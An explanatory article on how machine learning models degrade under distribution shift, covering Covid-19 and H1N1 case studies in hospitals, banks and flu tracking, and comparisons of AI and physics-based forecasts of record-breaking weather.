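# How AI models hold up in unprecedented events such as pandemics, and what can go wrong when they are continually updated

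## Why models trained on the past fail when conditions change

A machine learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from patterns in past examples rather than from rules a person wrote. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to die or need a bed, and banks use them to estimate credit risk. Chatbots work the same way, using patterns in text. The patterns stay useful as long as new cases resemble the old ones. A pandemic or a record heatwave can make new cases very different within weeks, but the model keeps producing predictions.

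The obvious remedy is to update the model with newer data, but this creates new problems. Anyone responsible for such a system therefore has to ask how well it will hold up in an event unlike anything in its training data, and what can go wrong if they keep updating it.

### How a model learns from past cases

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, built models to predict which surgical patients at a Munich hospital would die. The first model used the records of 107,468 patients who had surgery between June 2014 and March 2020. Each record held what the staff knew before the operation (the inputs, such as age, laboratory values and the number of blood units ordered) and whether the patient died (the outcome). Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit the recorded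 outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then uses a new patient's inputs to estimate their probability of death.

This procedure does not distinguish causes of death from hospital practices. One of the strongest predictors in the Munich model was the number of consultations before surgery, which Andonov and colleagues interpreted as a sign of how many other illnesses a patient has. The median rose from two to three in the first wave of Covid-19. It was still three after the second wave, when the mix of patients had nearly returned to normal, so at least part of the rise probably came from a change in practice or record-keeping. The model cannot distinguish an extra consultation that resulted from such a change from one that a frail patient needed.

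Developers usually test a model by holding back some of the recorded cases, training on the rest, and comparing the model's predictions with the held-back outcomes. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (such as a patient who died) above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is a fair guide to performance on future cases only if they come from the same mix as the recorded ones. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) tested this at a hospital in Linz, Austria, in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*. On patients picked at random from the whole of 2020, their best model for diagnosing Covid-19 had an AUROC of 0.92. When they trained on data up to October and tested on November and December, much as a hospital would have to use past patients to diagnose new ones, the AUROC was 0.81.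 The random draw had let the model train on patients from the same weeks as its test patients. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) found similar overestimates in several other medical datasets in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. They also reviewed the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that none took time into account in its evaluation.

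### Inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two, splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of case is. P(y|x) describes how likely the outcome is for a given kind of case, which is what a model is trained to estimate. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, and it can come from a change in one or both factors of the formula. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sorts the sources of change this way, and theoretical work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still uses the same division. Lu and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, but in its narrower sense the term means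 a change in P(y|x) alone. The narrower sense is more useful because changes in the two factors make models fail in different ways.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Face masks caused this kind of shift. In July 2020 NIST, the US standards agency, tested 89 pre-pandemic face recognition programs on photographs with digitally added masks. The programs had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and a mask does not change the correct answer. The most accurate programs failed to recognize a person about 5% of the time, up from about 0.3% without masks, and many otherwise competent ones failed 20% to 50% of the time.

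Masked faces caused errors even though the relation P(y|x) had not changed, because a model only approximates that relation, and does so well only where it had plenty of examples. It had few or no examples of masked faces. By contrast, a surgical model trained on many elderly patients might cope well with a sudden rise in their number. In principle, adding examples where the training data is sparse can also fix the problem. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, from December 2020, reported that some developers' newer programs made up to ten times fewer errors than their earlier ones, though developers did not have to disclose whether they had designed the newer programs with masks in mind.

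Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) examined a model that estimated the risk of death for Covid-19 patients in the New York area. The model was trained on data from the first wave, when 21.0% of admitted patients died within 28 days, compared with 10.1% in the second wave. In the second wave, it still ranked patients adequately (AUROC 0.77), but its risk estimates were on average about five percentage points too high. Doctors had learned to treat the disease better, partly with drugs such as dexamethasone, and hospitals may also have admitted less severe cases. If the model's inputs did not record such a difference in severity, it too would appear as a change in P(y|x), because a patient with the same age and blood values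 was now less likely to die.

No training method can guard against this kind of shift in general. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind because the learning procedure has no access to the change. It can also be slower to detect. Masks are visible in the inputs on the first day, whereas a change in 28-day mortality takes at least 28 days to show in the outcomes.

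Real events usually change both the data a model receives and what those data indicate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after Covid-19 had changed both the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and sepsis.

### When only the frequency of the outcome changes

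An outcome can also become rarer or more common while the people who have it, and the people who do not, look the same as before. An unchanged model can then go from useful to nearly useless.

Suppose a test for an illness flags 80% of ill people (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 90% of healthy people as healthy (its specificity). It is given to 1,000 people, first when 10% of them are ill and then when 2% are.

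| Per 1,000 people | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 20 |
| Ill people flagged (80%) | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy people | 900 | 980 |
| Healthy people flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

A nurse who answers these alerts would find nearly half of them justified in the first setting and one in seven in the second. The Munich surgical model had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93% on pre-pandemic patients, but only about 9% of its alerts were right because fewer than 1% of the patients died.

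In the notation above, P(x|y) has stayed the same, but P(y) has changed, which also changes P(y|x). Strictly speaking, this is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but it is unusually easy to correct. If the new frequency is known, the old estimates can be rescaled without retraining the model, by multiplying the odds it gave by the new odds of illness in the population and dividing by the old odds. For an alert in the example, odds of 80 to 90 become odds of 16 to 98, which is the 14% in the table.

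Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC all depend on P(x|y) alone, so a change only in how common the outcome is does not affect them. In Linz, the share of tested cases that were positive rose from about 4.5% between March and October 2020 to about 30% in the last two months of the year. That rise by itself could not have lowered the AUROC, so the features of the positive cases, the negative cases or both must also have changed.

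### Ranking and calibration

The New York model ranked patients tolerably well but gave wrong probabilities. It had lost calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% risk of death, about 20% of them die. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the ranking, which stays the same even if every probability is halved.

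Some uses of a model require only that it rank patients correctly, while others require accurate probabilities. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then ran it on visits from the next six years. The AUROC, which measures ranking, went from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, so a doctor could have kept using the model to decide whom to see first. But the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grew from 0.012 to 0.047, and a manager could no longer have used the model to forecast how many beds the hospital would need. That forecast is the sum of the patients' probabilities of admission, and its error grew from almost nothing to 7.4 beds a day. The worst quarterly deterioration came in early 2022, with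 Western Australia's first major Covid-19 wave.

A model can become miscalibrated when actual death rates change or when its predictions do. In New York, the death rate fell more than the predictions did. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* reports that average predicted mortality for Covid-19 patients in Barcelona rose from 18.1% in the first wave to 23.5% in the third, while actual mortality stayed near 20%.

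### Sudden, gradual, passing and lasting change

Conditions can also shift without a crisis. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained a model on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis had dropped by 0.09. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, that meant roughly one more missed case. A yearly review can catch a decline this slow.

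During the sudden first wave in Munich, the share of emergency admissions rose from 18.0% to 22.8%, and the pre-pandemic model's AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.914. By the summer, emergencies were back at 18.3%, and the same model, without being updated, recovered to 0.931 and later to 0.944. But a change in record-keeping lasted. Before the pandemic, 29% of the records lacked the anaesthetist's standard rating of how ill the patient was, compared with only 15% after the second wave. Much of the difficulty of updating comes from not knowing in advance which changes will last. As Andonov and colleagues point out, nobody could have foreseen at the start that conditions would largely return to normal.

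An event is unprecedented for a model if the training data cont ​ains nothing like it. The world had lived through pandemics before 2020, but the Munich records began in 2014. Familiar conditions can also occur in a new combination. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report a survey of 26 banks operating in the UK, about 35% of which said that Covid-19 had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. They point to rising unemployment together with mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce their payments. The training data already included unemployment, but presumably seldom with so many borrowers excused from paying. Because the survey was small and did not measure how large the damage was, it shows little more than that the problem was common.

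### Ways of updating a system

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Continual updating means changing a system in use again and again on the basis of new data or experience. In practice there is a range between the two, from the least continuous to the most:

- **Occasional retraining.** People train a new version when they judge that the old one no longer serves. Medicine has long worked this way, and Zhou and colleagues note that hospitals still use fixed risk scores from many years ago.
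- **Scheduled retraining.** A new version follows at set intervals whether or not anything seems wrong. Williams and colleagues tried quarterly and half-yearly retraining, and both brought the average bed error down from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5. The developer also has to choose between training on the whole history and training on a recent window, which adapts faster but contains fewer cases.
- **Online learning.** The weights shift a little after each new observation. This suits tasks where the true outcome arrives quickly.
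- **Training on live users' reactions.** Ratings, corrections or continued use supply the reward signal, meaning the score that training teaches the model to raise. The users are reacting to the model's own outputs, so the model helps to produce the data that will later change it.
- **Stored memory with frozen weights.** The system saves notes, corrections or revised instructions and reads them back in later tasks. Its behavior can change after every conversation although no weight has moved.

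Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a 2026 industry newsletter, counts more than 20 startups built around some form of learning after release. Gradient Flow expects stored memory and revised instructions to spread first because they are inexpensive and people can inspect and undo them. Routinely updating a model's weights is harder, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. This is one observer's view of a young market, but the reasoning is sound within its limited scope.

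### A changed world and a changed system

When a frozen model's performance drops, the cause must be a change in the cases, the outcomes or the way staff record them. A continually updated model may also show behavioral drift, a gradual change in what it does, even if the world stays the same. Someone looking only at a falling score can't tell which has happened. The cause matters because the model may need an update if the world has changed, but a harmful update should be reversed.

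Keeping an old version of a model makes it possible to tell whether the world has changed or an update has made the model worse. Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and updated models side by side for a while and comparing their results. If both do worse on new cases than they used to, the world has probably changed. If only the updated model does worse, the update is the likely cause. Testing on a fixed set of old cases provides a second check, because the cases stay the same and any change in the scores must come from the system.

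The separation is not always clean, because a model can also change the people who use it. Finlayson and colleagues cite software for reading mammograms that radiologists relied on so heavily that they became worse at spotting disease. A model can change the conditions of its own use in this way even when its weights are frozen.

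## What two pandemics did to models in use

Judging how an event affected a model requires comparing the model's predictions at the time with what then happened, and its accuracy during the event with its accuracy before. Few organizations publish all of this, so the evidence from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic and Covid-19 is patchy. One of the best-known cases does not measure accuracy.

### Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015

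In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from people's Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's figures came out within about a day.

Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe how the system worked. Google counted the weekly searches for 50 million common queries and picked about 40 that had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures since 2003. It then fitted a straight line between the two, using log-odds (the logarithm of a share divided by one minus that share):

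log-odds(share of visits for flu-like illness) = a + b × log-odds(share of searches on the chosen queries)

The data covered only ordinary seasonal flu. Nearly half of the chosen search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia.

When H1N1 reached the United States in spring 2009, searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with the illness, but people searched for symptoms of complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia less than Google would have expected from the CDC's figures. This was concept drift, because the same number of these searches now corresponded to more flu.

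On September 24, 2009, in an annual update it had already planned, Google replaced the model with one that also used data from the pandemic's first months. The new version used about 160 queries, and those about complications made up only 17% of the search volume. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared both versions with the CDC's figures. It measured the size of each epidemic by adding up the percentage points by which the share of visits for flu-like illness exceeded its normal level for the season each week.

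| Epidemic | Google model | CDC total | Google total | Google ÷ CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original, in live use | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Spring 2009 | Revised, fitted afterwards | 10.3 | 9.7 | 0.94 |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised, in live use | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Revised, in live use | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

The original model missed almost the whole spring wave. Google had fitted the revised model to those same weeks, so its 0.94 for that wave is not a forecast. The pandemic's second wave, from August to December 2009, is a fairer test because most of it came after the revised model's training data ended. Cook and colleagues found that the original's typical error over those months would have been 2.3 percentage points, against 0.7 for the revised version.

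Three years later the revised model was badly wrong in the other direction. At the peak of the 2012–13 season it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of visits, when the true figure was 6.1%, and it placed the peak three weeks late. Nobody has established why. Olson and colleagues suggest that search habits had changed and that the epidemic differed from earlier ones in its timing, geography and the ages of those affected. The review *Social media* points to heavy news coverage of flu, which prompts healthy people to search for it, and to other illnesses with similar symptoms. Google was also changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which can raise the count for a query even when flu has not increased. Google recalibrated the model again for 2013–14, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, and stopped publishing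 estimates in 2015. It is unknown whether the original model would have done better in 2012–13, because its published estimates end in 2009.

Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, concluded that both versions had performed well during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues found substantial flaws in both. Part of the disagreement comes from correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together and so doesn't change if every estimate is doubled. In autumn 2009 the original model's estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the CDC's figures, although its typical error was nearly four times what it had been before the pandemic. Such a model would be little help to a health department that needs to know how many patients to expect. In later years the department could have done better by projecting forward the CDC's own figures from a few weeks earlier.

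### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic Systems had released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Three to four weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 patient arrived, nurses were reporting too many alerts.

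In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared these reports with the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned each hospital's data to the date of its first Covid-19 case and used the same alert threshold at all of them, with at most one alert per patient per day. The last column of the table shows how many alerts the same number of patients would have produced at the rate seen three weeks before the first case.

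| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

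By the third week after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than before but 43% more alerts. At the earlier rate per patient, they would have had about 620 alerts a day instead of 1,363.

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer healthy patients on the wards. But having fewer healthy patients cannot increase the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the rest would have produced 953 a day, as before. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, from Covid-19 patients whose readings resembled sepsis, or from both. The weekly figures fit this explanation, since alerts rose by only 13% in the first two weeks, when the number of patients fell by 30%, and then by 44% over the next three weeks, when it fell by just 5%.

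Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis, so none of this shows that the model became less accurate. Many of the extra alerts may have picked out people in real danger, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The study does support the nurses' complaint about workload, because a nurse has to answer every alert, right or wrong. Hospitals had also designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and it may not be what a Covid-19 patient needs.

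The model was also not very accurate to begin with, so the pandemic can't be blamed for all of the false alarms that nurses met in April 2020. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that Epic released in 2022, using patients from 2023 to 2025. At four health systems, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

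### Diagnosing Covid-19 while Covid-19 was changing

Models that hospitals built during the pandemic to detect Covid-19 had a different problem, because the conditions they had learned from were only months old and already changing. The Linz blood-test model had an AUROC of 0.92 on randomly chosen patients from 2020 but only 0.81 on patients from the end of that year. Roland and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which most of the patients without Covid-19 came from before the pandemic, and the same kind of model reached 0.96.

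About a third of the drop from 0.96 to 0.81 was not caused by changes in the pandemic over time. Doctors in 2020 ordered Covid-19 tests for people they suspected of having it, and these people can have similar blood values whether or not they are infected. Patients from 2019 are much easier to tell apart from Covid-19 cases. Roland and colleagues note that other published studies had estimated their models' performance using this easier comparison, so some of those models would have performed worse in hospitals than estimated even if the pandemic had not changed.

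All six machine learning methods that Roland and colleagues tried lost accuracy on the later patients. The best single blood value, used alone, hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the random patients and 0.66 on the later ones. It was still far less accurate than the models, but the comparison suggests that much of the models' gain from combining many measurements was specific to the period. Models that predicted which Covid-19 patients would die lost less accuracy, with the best falling from 0.88 to 0.86. No hospital used any of these models on patients, so the figures only show what would probably have gone wrong if one had.

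### A national risk score for veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to rank more than five million patients by their risk of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the model to patient records from each December between 2016 and 2020. Of the patients in the top 10% in 2016, 18.3% died or were hospitalized within 90 days. In 2020, 14.3% did, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable.

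The fall has a simple explanation. Because the model always flags the same share of patients, the share of flags that are right depends on only two other numbers:

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × frequency of the outcome ÷ 10%

Sensitivity was about 48% in both years, so the model was as good at finding patients at risk in 2020 as in 2016. But the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.76% of patients to 2.97%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 18% for 2016 and 14% for 2020, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. The decline still mattered because the health system tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care (care that relieves symptoms in serious illness). Among those who did, the proportion of false alarms rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores.

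Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the pandemic, but the dates only partly fit. The biggest single-year drop, from about 18% to 16%, was in the scores from December 2019. The 90-day window for those scores ended in March 2020, when Covid-19 had barely begun to reduce US hospital admissions. Something else probably contributed, and anyone who simply compared 2016 with 2020 would attribute its effect to the pandemic.

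### Models that held up

Some medical models held up fairly well. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, using older records, and tested them on later records up to 2021. The AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models, and there was no surge in alerts during the pandemic. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium became less well calibrated, but the researchers estimated that the change was too small to make decisions based on them less useful.

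Most of these researchers worked for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software. Also, only about 2% of patients or fewer had sepsis or delirium, so a significance test could have missed a moderate decline. But *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a model for blood cultures, which are laboratory tests for bacteria in the blood. From October 2021 to September 2022, the model's AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of its original tests, even though 328 of the patients had Covid-19 and the training data had included no such patients. By then, however, the hospital had been treating Covid-19 for well over a year, so the study cannot show how the model would have performed in March 2020.

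### Banks, shops and fraud

There is much less evidence outside medicine. The best is still the Bank of England's survey of August 2020, in which about 35% of the 26 banks reported harm. *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021) adds that 8% reported an improvement, so about 15 of the 26 reported neither. The sample is small, but these banks held around 88% of all UK bank assets.

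The survey asked each bank for a single judgment about model performance, without separating credit models from those for fraud or customer service, so it cannot show which kinds got worse. Bholat and colleagues note that traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the problem was not limited to machine learning. The survey took place in August 2020, when many borrowers had permission to postpone their payments and the government was fully guaranteeing emergency business loans, which banks could grant without checking whether the borrower was creditworthy. A credit model's mistakes show up when borrowers default, and many defaults could not have happened yet, so some banks that reported no harm may have answered too early to see it.

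Half of the banks said that the pandemic had made machine learning and data science more important to their future operations, and none said it had made them less important.

Retailers and payment companies seem to have published few before-and-after figures, and much of the available material comes from firms with something to sell. TDWI's *How the COVID-19 Pandemic is Accelerating the Need for Model Monitoring* is an article by the chief data scientist of Domino Data Lab, which sells companies a platform for running their models. It says the pandemic had made models in every industry "largely ineffective" and gives toilet paper shortages as an example of the results. It offers no measurements, and shops would have run out of toilet paper in March 2020 with or without a forecasting model. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the banks' answers.

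### What separated the failures from the rest

There are few cases and no two are alike, so any pattern is tentative. The most plausible one is that models did worse when their inputs depended on how people respond to illness. Google Flu Trends used people's searches, and the original sepsis model used the antibiotics that doctors had prescribed. People can respond differently when a new disease arrives, even though the biology of the old ones is the same. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues deliberately removed such inputs before training, including laboratory tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. This may be one reason their models stayed stable, but nobody has run the same models with and without such inputs through a pandemic. Kolla and colleagues did retrain the veterans' model without the inputs that had shifted most, and it made no difference, as one would expect if the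 decline came mostly from the outcome becoming rarer.

How staff use a model matters at least as much. Several of the models that "held up" were judged by AUROC. The veterans' model also held up by that measure, but a clinic that acted on its flags wasted a larger share of its effort in 2020 than in 2016.

Published cases probably exaggerate the typical loss in one respect, because people study a model when something has visibly gone wrong. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals because nurses at one of them had complained. A hospital where nothing went wrong has little reason to write a paper unless the people involved also make the model, as Dedalus does.

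Evaluations can also miss damage when they exclude unusual weeks or average over long periods. Cook and colleagues left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their calculations because media attention had made searches erratic, although health officials most needed a reliable estimate in such weeks. Kolla and colleagues looked at one set of scores a year, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compared whole years. A yearly figure could have missed the rise in sepsis alerts, which more than doubled as a share of patients within three weeks. It could also have missed the Munich surgical model's loss of accuracy in the first wave, most of which the model then recovered without an update.

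## Testing a model against conditions outside its records

A team cannot test a model on an event that has not happened yet, but it can use existing data to test the model on cases unlike those it learned from. It can split the data by date, score the rarest cases separately, keep a whole past crisis out of training, or alter the data to imitate a shock, and a model that passes one of these tests can fail another.

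### Splitting the data by date

The simplest test is to train the model on everything before a chosen date and test it on everything after. In Linz, this showed that randomly splitting the records had made the blood-test model look better than it was.

Developers must not let data from after the cutoff date influence the model, even when they choose between versions or calculate the averages used to rescale the inputs. Each person should also appear on only one side of the split, or the test will partly measure how well the model predicts outcomes for patients it was trained on. Guo and colleagues ensured this in their intensive-care study by using one admission per patient. Repeating the test with several cutoff dates shows how much accuracy usually falls in a year.

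Testing a model on records from after a cutoff date shows only how it handles the changes that happened in that period. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on operations at the Munich hospital from 2014 to 2019. On patients from January to March 2020, the models' average AUROC for predicting death was 0.92, slightly better than on older cases held back from training. A team that tested only on those months would have had good reason to put one of the models into use. On patients from April and May, the average was 0.87. Another score, roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all possible alert thresholds, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Only 22 patients died in those two months, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

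### Scoring record-breaking weather separately

Even when the test data include extreme events, an average over all cases can hide how a model handled them. Weather forecasting offers the best evidence, because forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather and AI models can be compared with a good alternative, physics-based models, which compute future weather from equations of atmospheric motion. AI weather models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

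In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of weather outside the range of 1979–2017, the period on which most of their AI models were trained. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature in those 39 years. Any higher temperature at midnight or noon (universal time) in 2020 counted as a heat record, so an unusually mild January day could be one. They kept the same threshold after a record was broken, because the models had not been trained on the new record.

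This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many records, so there were far fewer separate events. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 cases. If a model's squared errors were ten times as large on heat records as elsewhere, its average squared error across all cases would rise by less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts up to a few days ahead. The two AI models with forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern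 that year.

The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if each model had a soft cap near the local record. A model with such a cap would forecast about 1 degree too low when the record was broken by 1 degree, and about 4 degrees too low when it was broken by 4. HRES's temperature errors barely changed with the margin, though it did underestimate the strongest winds somewhat. Zhang and colleagues explain that the AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, while HRES uses the equations of physics, which still hold at temperatures nobody has recorded.

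All three AI models underestimated heat records in a similar way, so a second AI model trained on the same data may be a poor check on the first. This is one reason to keep running physics-based forecasts alongside AI. The AI models' forecasts of when records would be broken were also correlated, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the models err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation alone is weak evidence of this, since accurate models would also agree with one another.

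### Whether the comparison was fair

Zhang and colleagues picked their cases by what happened, and this can make even a perfect forecast look bad. Suppose that on many days the best possible forecast is 30°C, and the actual temperatures scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The forecast is right on average, but it falls short if one looks only at the hottest days:

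| Days counted | Average shortfall of the 30°C forecast |
|---|---|
| All days | 0 degrees |
| Days above 32°C | 3.1 degrees |
| Days above 34°C | 4.7 degrees |
| Days above 36°C | 6.6 degrees |

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that the shortfall can grow in nearly a straight line even when a forecast has no cap. GraphCast and similar models train to minimize squared error, which teaches them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, so they should fall further short on more extreme records. The growth in error is therefore much weaker evidence of a cap than it first appears. However, this objection does not explain why HRES did better, because a physics-based forecast with no better information would, on average, fall short on the same days too.

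To avoid selecting cases by outcome, Zhang and colleagues also compared errors in cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller errors. But this check leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, and missed records were one of GraphCast's main weaknesses. A further comparison covered both missed records and false alarms, and HRES also did better on that one.

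What to count as the true weather is harder to settle. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts its forecasts. They also scored versions of two AI models against that analysis, and HRES still scored better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, looking mainly at forecasts two days ahead. HRES had the smallest errors on heat and cold records when scored against the analysis, but all three AI models beat it when scored against ERA5. HRES had the smaller errors on wind records whichever reference they used.

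The two reference datasets often differ on extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analysis, using the same thresholds. Only 317,268 were in both. The finding that AI models underestimate record winds is therefore more reliable than the finding about heat.

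### Newer weather models

The models in Zhang's test each give a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the test, called them an "older generation" (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer AI systems produce an ensemble of dozens of slightly different forecasts. If 6 of 60 forecasts exceed the old record, the forecast chance of a new record is 10%. The natural comparison for these systems is ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

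Wessel and colleagues made this comparison for heat records in 2022, using forecasts up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's past errors, reduced its figure to 9% to 16%. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so the raw gap overstates the practical difference. WeatherNext 2 still had a better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, its score was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%.

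Wessel and colleagues counted records against 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" may have had precedents in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting records against 1979–2021. All four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference. In forecasts two days ahead, their scores for heat records were 18% to 34% better.

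These scores cover all cases, including those in which no record fell. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability to a record being broken. When records did fall, it scored about the same as the physics-based ensemble. Fewer false alarms would help a city that opens cooling centers after every warning, but reducing them is different from predicting unprecedented heat. The other three models improved on both kinds of case. Only 28 heat cases in the whole year broke a record by a large margin, too few to support a firm conclusion about such extremes.

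The results for heat records depend on both the type of model and the reference:

| Study | AI models | Scored against | Better on heat records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Single forecasts, 2020 | ERA5 for AI, analysis for HRES | Physics |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Single forecasts, 2020 | ERA5 | AI |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Single forecasts, 2020 | ECMWF analysis | Physics |
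| Wessel and colleagues | Ensembles, 2022 | ECMWF analysis | AI |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensembles, 2022 | ERA5 | Mixed |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensembles, 2022 | Weather stations | AI |
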